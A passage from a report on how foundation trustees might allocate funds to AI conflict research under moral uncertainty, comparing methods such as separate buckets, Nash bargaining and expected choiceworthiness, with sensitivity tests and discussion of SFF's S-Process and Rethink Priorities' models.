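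Money can also move within a charity. Suppose CLR would have spent $500,000 of its general funds on SPIs anyway. If the foundation gives $500,000 for SPIs only, CLR can use that money for research on AI personalities instead, and the SPI work stays the same size. The trustees could avoid this by paying for particular new posts and asking CLR to maintain its existing spending on SPIs. They should also look at CLR's unrestricted reserves, which were £2.5 million at the end of 2024, or about 20 months of its 2025 budget.

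The Survival and Flourishing Fund sometimes promises to match outside donations to a charity at a fixed rate, up to a limit. At a one-to-one rate, a $100,000 donation brings in another $100,000. The match adds money to the field only if the fund would otherwise have kept it or spent it outside the field.

### Donors who wait for each other

Displacement can leave a project unfunded even when two donors both want it. Suppose a $1 million project on AI threats would also make AI systems easier to control. It scores 120 on the upside-focused view, where alignment scores 100, and 150 on the suffering-focused view, where other conflict research scores 100. Two donors, one holding each view, have $1 million each to spend. The table leaves out the value each donor places on the other's separate grants.

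| Who pays for the project | Upside-focused donor | Suffering-focused donor |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100 | 100 |
| Upside-focused donor | 120 | 250 |
| Suffering-focused donor | 220 | 150 |
| Each pays half | 170 | 200 |

Each donor would rather pay the full cost than lose the project, but each does best if the other pays. If both hold out, the project gets nothing. This is similar to the problem of the two AIs that each lock in a demand for 60%, and it has a similar solution. Each donor can sign a pledge to pay half if the other does the same. Both then do better than they would by paying alone, and neither gains by waiting.

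Most conflict research leaves less room for such an agreement. If a project scored 30 on the upside-focused view, the upside-focused donor wouldn't pay for any of it, so the suffering-focused donor would have to cover the cost or offer the other donor something in return through moral trade.

### The Survival and Flourishing Fund's process

The Survival and Flourishing Fund has a working method for dividing one donor's money when evaluators disagree. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) describes a round in which twelve evaluators, called recommenders, advised Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. For each applicant, each recommender provided a curve showing how much good they thought another dollar would do as the applicant's funding grew. Tallinn used similar curves to show how much he wanted to defer to each recommender. The recommenders could revise their curves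 during the round, and Tallinn could make final adjustments.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) converts the curves into grants with an algorithm that takes turns among the recommenders and allocates each person's money according to their own curves.

Suppose a suffering-focused recommender has $10 million to allocate. She values the first dollar for conflict research at 100, falling by 10 for every $1 million the field receives, and values every dollar for alignment at 10. She would give the first $9 million to conflict research and the last $1 million to alignment. If another donor had already given conflict research $4 million and she included this in her curve, she would start at 60 and give the field only $5 million. The curves therefore account for other people's giving, as long as the recommenders know about it.

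Recommenders don't need to share a scale, because the algorithm can follow each person's own ranking of where the next dollar should go. The process can also protect unpopular projects. The fund's *SFF-2022-H1 S-Process recommendations announcement* says the process favours projects that at least one recommender is excited about over projects that all of them would like to fund.

In 2025, CLR's recommended grant was $200,000 out of a total of $34.33 million, or about 0.6%. The six recommenders in the Main Track and the three in the Fairness Track gave CLR nothing, and the three in the Freedom Track gave it $83,000. The other $117,000 came from a simulated recommender that averages everyone's curves with equal influence. It gave CLR about 3% of the money it allocated, a much larger share than the human recommenders did. Perhaps several recommenders liked CLR but liked other applicants more,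 or perhaps one enthusiast raised the average.

The range of moral views in the process depends on who the recommenders are, because they speak for themselves and nobody has to represent a suffering-focused view. Reserving money for a group also doesn't fix how much it will allocate. The fund expected each of the smaller tracks to recommend between $2 million and $4 million in 2025, but the Freedom Track recommended $13.99 million and the Fairness Track $1.8 million. Recommenders may also be tempted to understate their enthusiasm for popular charities so that colleagues pay for them, which is another case of the waiting problem.

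For 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2026) planned to distribute $20 million to $40 million. It also added separate rounds for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, each with its own recommenders and an estimated $2 million to $4 million. The trustees could copy this by appointing one recommender for each moral view and following the suffering-focused recommender's advice on the first $10 million.

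### What a small share can mean

Coefficient Giving and similar funders give conflict research a tiny share of the money they direct, but they may still take the views behind it seriously. Suppose a funder gives away $1 billion a year and has 10% credence in the suffering-focused view. It sets aside a $100 million bucket for that view, but the field can use only $2 million more a year, which is the trustees' $10 million spread over five years. The funder spends the other $98 million in the bucket on alignment, so conflict research gets 0.2% of the total budget.

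A shortage of projects is therefore a plausible explanation, and the history of AI safety supports it. In 2019, Coefficient Giving granted $250,000 to a programme that later became ML Alignment & Theory Scholars. The programme began with five fellows and no permanent full-time staff, and now trains around 100 researchers at a time. Coefficient Giving says a lack of talent and strategic clarity held back its early work on AI. When it later judged that money and talent were the main limits on technical safety research, it issued a detailed call for proposals, which helped to more than triple its spending in one year.

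But a shortage of projects can also result from neglect. Coefficient Giving says that for many of its best grants, it had to recruit a founder or help create an organisation before there was anything to fund. A funder that took AI conflict seriously would presumably spend some staff time doing the same. If it has only waited for applications, we can learn little from the lack of good ones.

Doubt about whether the research helps or harms could also explain a small share. The Center on Long-Term Risk says in its *Summer Update 2025* that many intuitive ways to reduce s-risks backfire. If the field's leading charity is cautious, an outside funder can reasonably start with small grants.

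Funders may also divide the work on purpose. Macroscopic lists conflict among its priorities, so Coefficient Giving could sensibly leave most of the field to it. This works only if each knows roughly what the other will spend. If each wrongly assumes that the other will pay, good projects go unfunded, even though it looks like a division of labour from outside. Coefficient Giving is on CLR's list of donors, which suggests that it hasn't left the field entirely to others.

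To tell these explanations apart, an outsider would need to know which proposals a funder turned down and why. Rejecting a proposal because the researcher was weak suggests a shortage of projects, while rejecting it because it might make threats more credible suggests doubt about the effect. If a funder rejected a strong SPI project because alignment does more to protect a flourishing future, it applied the upside-focused view's standard, and its credence in the suffering-focused view had no effect on the decision. Funders rarely publish such reasons. The trustees could record their reasons for declining each conflict proposal, so that their successors can tell whether a small grant reflected the field's limits or the foundation's standards.

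## Testing how far the share moves

The table shows the share of the foundation's $100 million that each method gives to AI conflict research. All the methods use the same credences, scores and room for funding.

| Method | Share for conflict research |
|---|---|
| Following the likeliest view | 0% |
| Expected choiceworthiness, with or without normalisation | 0% |
| Borda rule | 0% |
| Separate buckets, equal or sized by credence | 10% |
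| One merged long-term bucket | 0% |
| Plurality, pairwise or ranked-choice voting without deals | 0% |
| Approval voting with an 80% standard | 5.8% to 10% |
| Proportional chances voting | 0% or 10%, depending on the deals |
| Maximin | 4.6% |
| Nash bargaining, if failure means spending nothing | 6.8% |
| Nash bargaining, if failure means separate buckets | 10% |
| Nash bargaining with the other fallbacks | 0% to 6.2% |
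| Property rights | 10% |

Maximin picks the division that does best for the least satisfied view. The table measures satisfaction as a percentage of the best score each view could get, and the chosen division gives all three views about 54%. Maximin ignores credences, so a view with 1% credence would count as much as one with 50%.

### A procedure

The trustees can test any of these results in five steps.

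1. Write down a plausible range for every input, and where the range came from, before calculating any shares.
2. Change one input at a time across its range, leave the rest alone, and record the value at which the grant appears, disappears or reaches its limit.
3. Put every input back and change the method.
4. Change pairs of inputs that could easily be wrong together.
5. Set each recorded value beside the evidence for that input, and mark those that fall inside the plausible range.

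The last step matters most. A grant that disappears only if a credence falls from 10% to 0.1% is fairly safe, but one that disappears if it falls to 6% depends on estimating the credence more precisely than anyone can.

### Changing one input

The table shows the grant for conflict research, in millions of dollars, after each of five separate changes. Nash bargaining here uses the fallback in which the foundation spends nothing.

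| Change | Likeliest view | Expected choice-worthiness | Separate buckets | Merged bucket | Approval voting | Nash bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5.8–10 | 6.8 |
| Suffering-focused credence 5%, upside-focused 55% | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5.8–10 | 0 |
| Room for funding $3 million | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0.2–3 | 3 |
| Room for funding $30 million | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 21.8–28.6 | 6.8 |
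| Conflict research scores 95 on the upside-focused view | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 5.8–10 | 10 |
| Alignment can use only $50 million | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 6.9–10 | 10 |

Halving the suffering-focused credence halves the separate bucket but eliminates the Nash grant. If the foundation gave conflict research nothing, moving $1 million there from alignment would raise the suffering-focused score by about 11.7%, lower the upside-focused score by 0.9% and lower the present-generation score by 0.4%. Weighted by the new credences, the gain is 0.59 percentage points and the losses total 0.66, so the money stays in alignment. If the upside-focused credence changes to offset each change in the suffering-focused credence, the Nash grant is zero until the suffering-focused credence passes about 5.6%. The grant then grows by about $1.5 million for each extra percentage point and reaches $10 million at about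 12%.

That range is uncomfortably narrow. The five trustees' private guesses had an average of 10% and a median of 5%, so whether Nash bargaining funds the field at all depends on which figure they use. The choice doesn't matter under expected choiceworthiness, because the suffering-focused credence would have to pass 30% before conflict research got any money. It doesn't matter under approval voting either, because the upside-focused and suffering-focused delegates hold 60 seats between them whether the smaller group has ten or one.

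Cutting the room for funding to $3 million lowers both the separate bucket and the Nash grant to 3%. Raising it to $30 million changes neither, but it has a large effect on approval voting. The suffering-focused delegates judge each proposal against the best result they could hope for, and that result is better when the field can use more money.

Under expected choiceworthiness, conflict research would get money if the majority rated it highly enough. If *x* is its upside-focused score, its average is 0.5*x* + 2 + 10, which has to exceed alignment's 59. That requires *x* to be above 94, and the trustees put it at 30. The field would also get money if the stakes on the suffering-focused view were at least about 4.6 times as large as the trustees assumed.

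The last row of the table drops the assumption that alignment research can absorb the whole budget. If alignment research could use only $50 million, even a funder who followed only the upside-focused view would give conflict research its full $10 million. A funder using expected choiceworthiness would still give it nothing, because that method ranks global health second. A supporter of conflict research might therefore learn more from studying how quickly returns to alignment research fall than from another argument about the ethics of suffering.

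With separate buckets, the share depends on the credence in the minority view until the field can absorb no more money. When views are compared on a single scale, the share depends on the stakes or the majority's rating. Evidence that raised the suffering-focused credence from 5% to 10% would double the grant from a separate bucket but leave the grant under expected choiceworthiness unchanged. Evidence that AI conflict was a serious threat to a flourishing future could raise the grant under expected choiceworthiness without changing the bucket's grant. Nash bargaining responds to both kinds of evidence, so its share changes often in the table.

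### Changing the method

Trustees who can't settle on a method may want to average several, as Rethink Priorities does in its Cross-Cause Fund, which pools donations and divides them among other funds. According to its *Methodology*, the researchers use each of six methods to allocate the whole budget, then average the results, weighted by their credence in each method. Rethink Priorities was averaging nine methods when the fund launched in May 2026. It also advises against putting more than 50% credence in any one method.

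If the trustees put 40% credence in separate buckets, 30% in Nash bargaining and 30% in expected choiceworthiness, the weighted average gives conflict research about $6 million. Moving ten points from buckets to expected choiceworthiness reduces the grant by $1 million, a much smaller change than switching methods entirely. But the grant is still sensitive to the inputs, and with 5% credence in suffering-focused views, the same weights give only $2 million. The average also depends on credences in methods, which are even harder to justify than credences in moral views. Rethink Priorities' *We should be more uncertain about cause prioritization* calls the evidence for using any particular method weak.

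The trustees should also vary the list of options, rerunning each method with one project added and one removed. Rethink Priorities reports that small changes to the set of projects can radically change the results, and the invented virus project did this to two of the trustees' methods.

### Changing two inputs together

Testing one change at a time can make a grant look safer than it is. If the suffering-focused credence falls from 10% to 7.5%, with the difference going to the upside-focused view, the Nash grant falls to $2.9 million. If the credence stays at 10% but conflict research is 20% less effective on every view than the trustees thought, the grant falls to $3.6 million. If both changes happen together, the grant falls to zero, while the separate bucket would still provide $7.5 million.

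The combination of credence and stakes matters for expected choiceworthiness too. At 5% credence, the stakes on the suffering-focused view would have to be about ten times as large as the trustees assumed, compared with about five times at 10%.

Testing every pair of inputs would take a long time and produce a table too long to be useful. The trustees can start with pairs that a single mistaken belief would affect. For example, someone who expects rival AI systems to appear sooner than they will has probably overestimated both the chance of conflict and the urgency of preventing it.

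### Attitudes to risk

So far the scores have been expected values, in which a one in a hundred chance of saving 1,000 people is as good as saving ten people for certain. Many funders don't think that way. Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?*, a 2023 report by Laura Duffy, distinguishes three kinds of aversion. A funder averse to the worst states of the world gives extra weight to preventing them. A funder averse to making no difference dislikes spending that achieves nothing or does harm. A funder averse to ambiguity is cautious wherever the probabilities themselves are unclear.

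The first two attitudes have opposite implications for conflict research. The report bases its model of the first attitude on the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk. A simple version ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best and squares the probability of doing at least as well as each one. This makes bad outcomes count for more and unlikely good ones for less.

In the three possible futures described earlier, raising the chance of flourishing from 10% to 11% did twenty times as much good as halving the risk of extreme suffering under plain expected value. Under the squared rule, it does only about twice as much good (about 2,100 units compared with 1,000), even for someone who values happiness as highly as suffering.

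The rule can also be applied to the difference a grant makes. The trustees' figures give $1 million of conflict research a 1.2 in 100 million chance of preventing a serious conflict and a 0.2 in 100 million chance of causing one. The rule squares the chance of success, which makes it negligible, and roughly doubles the weight of the chance of harm. The chance of harm then counts about 28 million times as much as the chance of success. The grant looks worse than doing nothing, although it is six times as likely to prevent a conflict as to cause one. A suffering-focused trustee who weighed grants this way would leave the field and spend her bucket on suffering that exists today.

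People disagree about whether that reaction is reasonable. *Better difference-making views* objects that this attitude may favour inaction almost everywhere, since nearly any intervention could backfire, including through unforeseeable side effects. A foundation is also one of many funders, and each could refuse to act because its own contribution was unlikely to matter, even when their combined contributions would matter a great deal. But a trustee can fairly say that she answers to people who expect the money to do something.

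Duffy estimated how each attitude changes the value of different kinds of giving. Each score below counts powers of ten, so 3 means at least 1,000 units of value per $1,000 and −5 means a loss of more than 100,000 units. The units differ between columns, so scores can be compared only within a column.

| Project | Expected value | Averse to making no difference | Averse to the worst outcomes | Averse to the worst outcomes and to ambiguity |
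|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky project against existential catastrophe | 5 | −5 | 4 | −4 |
| Safer project against existential catastrophe | 4 | −3 | 3 | 3 |
| Campaigns to free hens from cages | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Against Malaria Foundation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The two catastrophe projects assume benefits that last 10,000 to 100,000 years. The risky one has a higher expected value, but it is less likely to have any effect and there is less certainty that the effect would be good. Of the rows in the table, conflict research most resembles this risky project, which ranks first under expected value and under aversion to the worst outcomes, and last in the other two columns.

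In one of Rethink Priorities' models, a slightly risk-averse donor wouldn't give to any of the catastrophe projects. This donor required a 3% chance of saving 1,000 people, instead of 1%, before giving up the certainty of saving ten. But the study left out s-risks and diminishing returns, and many of its inputs were guesses, so it is weak evidence of how large the effect would be for conflict research.

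Rethink Priorities' *Causes and uncertainty* describes a similar split over insects, which are numerous but may not be able to suffer. One kind of risk aversion makes helping them more attractive, and two others make it less attractive.

The Donor Compass, a later model released as an online tool with the Cross-Cause Fund, gives an even sharper result. It recommends how to divide a donation according to the user's views. Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works* gives the example of a donor with $10 million who cares about humans now and in the far future. If the donor is risk-neutral, all the money goes to a biosecurity fund. If one setting is changed so that the model gives less and less weight to results above the 97.5th percentile and none above the 99.9th, all $10 million goes to GiveWell instead. GiveWell's score barely changes, from 20,024 to 19,796, while the biosecurity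 fund's falls from about 10³¹ to a large negative number.

If the donor puts 80% credence in the sceptical setting and 20% in the neutral one, dividing by credence gives $8 million to GiveWell and $2 million to biosecurity. Maximising expected choiceworthiness gives everything to biosecurity. Under that method, a funder who expresses her doubts about long shots as a risk setting can therefore end up following the view she considers less likely.

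Attitudes to risk can also support dividing money, independently of moral uncertainty. *How should risk and ambiguity affect our charitable giving?* argues that aversion to risk and aversion to ambiguity can each be a good reason to give to several organisations instead of only the most promising one. The trustees should record a risk attitude for each view separately, since the suffering-focused bucket is in danger only if that view's representatives dislike long shots.

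### Errors that every view shares

The trustees scored conflict research on all three views from a single guess, that $1 million removes one millionth of the risk of serious conflict, so the views are not independent checks on one another. If that guess is wrong, all three scores are wrong in the same direction. The table shows the grants, in millions of dollars, when the three conflict research scores are multiplied by the same factor and the scores for alignment and global health are unchanged.

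| True effectiveness, compared with the guess | Separate buckets | Nash bargaining | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 10 | 3.6 | 0 |
| 100% | 10 | 6.8 | 0 |
| 125% | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 250% | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Changing one score at a time would have hidden much of this. Nash bargaining gives the field nothing if its true effectiveness is below about 64% of the trustees' guess, but if only the suffering-focused score is wrong, the true score has to be below about 57% of the guess. Under expected choiceworthiness, the field gets money if all its scores rise 2.2 times, but if only the upside-focused score rises, it has to more than triple.

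Suppose instead that the trustees are twice as optimistic as they should be about all AI research, so that the scores for alignment and conflict research both need halving. The separate bucket still gives conflict research $10 million, and the Nash grant rises slightly, to $7.3 million. Under expected choiceworthiness, the entire $100 million moves from alignment to global health.

Working models contain shared errors of this kind. Rethink Priorities cuts the estimated value of every fund outside AI by 40%, to allow for the chance that advanced AI makes their work irrelevant. A staff member said he chose the figure by informally asking several people, including some at AI labs, and then using his own judgment. When a commenter suggested the cut was too small, he replied that raising it to 90% would not send much more money to AI. It would reduce the total for global catastrophic risks, probably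 because the cut also applies to work on pandemics and nuclear weapons.

Combining estimates can also make a guess look more certain than it is. For Rethink Priorities' *Cross-Cause Fund*, Duffy merged two estimates of how many hens a cage-free campaign helps per dollar and got 10, with a range of 3.6 to 29. She acknowledged in a reply to a reader that the two might not be independent, which would make the range too narrow. Similarly, if trustees asked three experts about conflict research and all three had learned the subject from the Center on Long-Term Risk, three similar answers would be little better evidence than one.

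### Warning signs

The clearest warning sign is a share that depends on one disputed number. The $6.8 million Nash grant is an example, because it disappears at a credence of about 5.6%, which lies between the trustees' median and average. Quoting the grant to one decimal place makes it look like a measurement. Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions* warns donors not to treat its recommended split as correct to the nearest percent, and says many nearby splits are probably just as defensible.

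A disputed number may be hard to see when it looks like a technical setting. In the Cross-Cause Fund's model, each worldview has its own weight for effects more than 500 years away. Staff confirmed to a reader that moving from zero to any meaningful weight can greatly change a fund's score. Rethink Priorities limits the effect by using 14 worldviews, five of which give no weight to anything beyond 100 years. The trustees' decision to list the suffering-focused view separately similarly looks like bookkeeping, but it is worth $10 million to the field.

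Choosing a method after seeing its result is another bad sign. A trustee can find equally good arguments for separate buckets, which favor conflict research, and for a merged bucket, and so can pick whichever gives the share they already wanted. Rethink Priorities argues that explicit models make this harder, because people have to accept the results once the numbers and formulas are set. That is true only if they set them before seeing the results. Rethink Priorities says it chose default scales for its Moral Parliament Tool that produced intuitive rankings of projects. This is sensible for a teaching tool, but the rankings can't then serve as evidence for the intuitions.

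Trustees may still change their minds. An absurd result can be a good reason to doubt a method, as it was for Gustafsson when he gave up My Favourite Theory. But the reason should apply equally to an example in which the favoured cause would lose. To make this easier, the trustees can run the methods on causes labelled A, B and C, and each write down a preferred method before anyone reveals which label belongs to conflict research.
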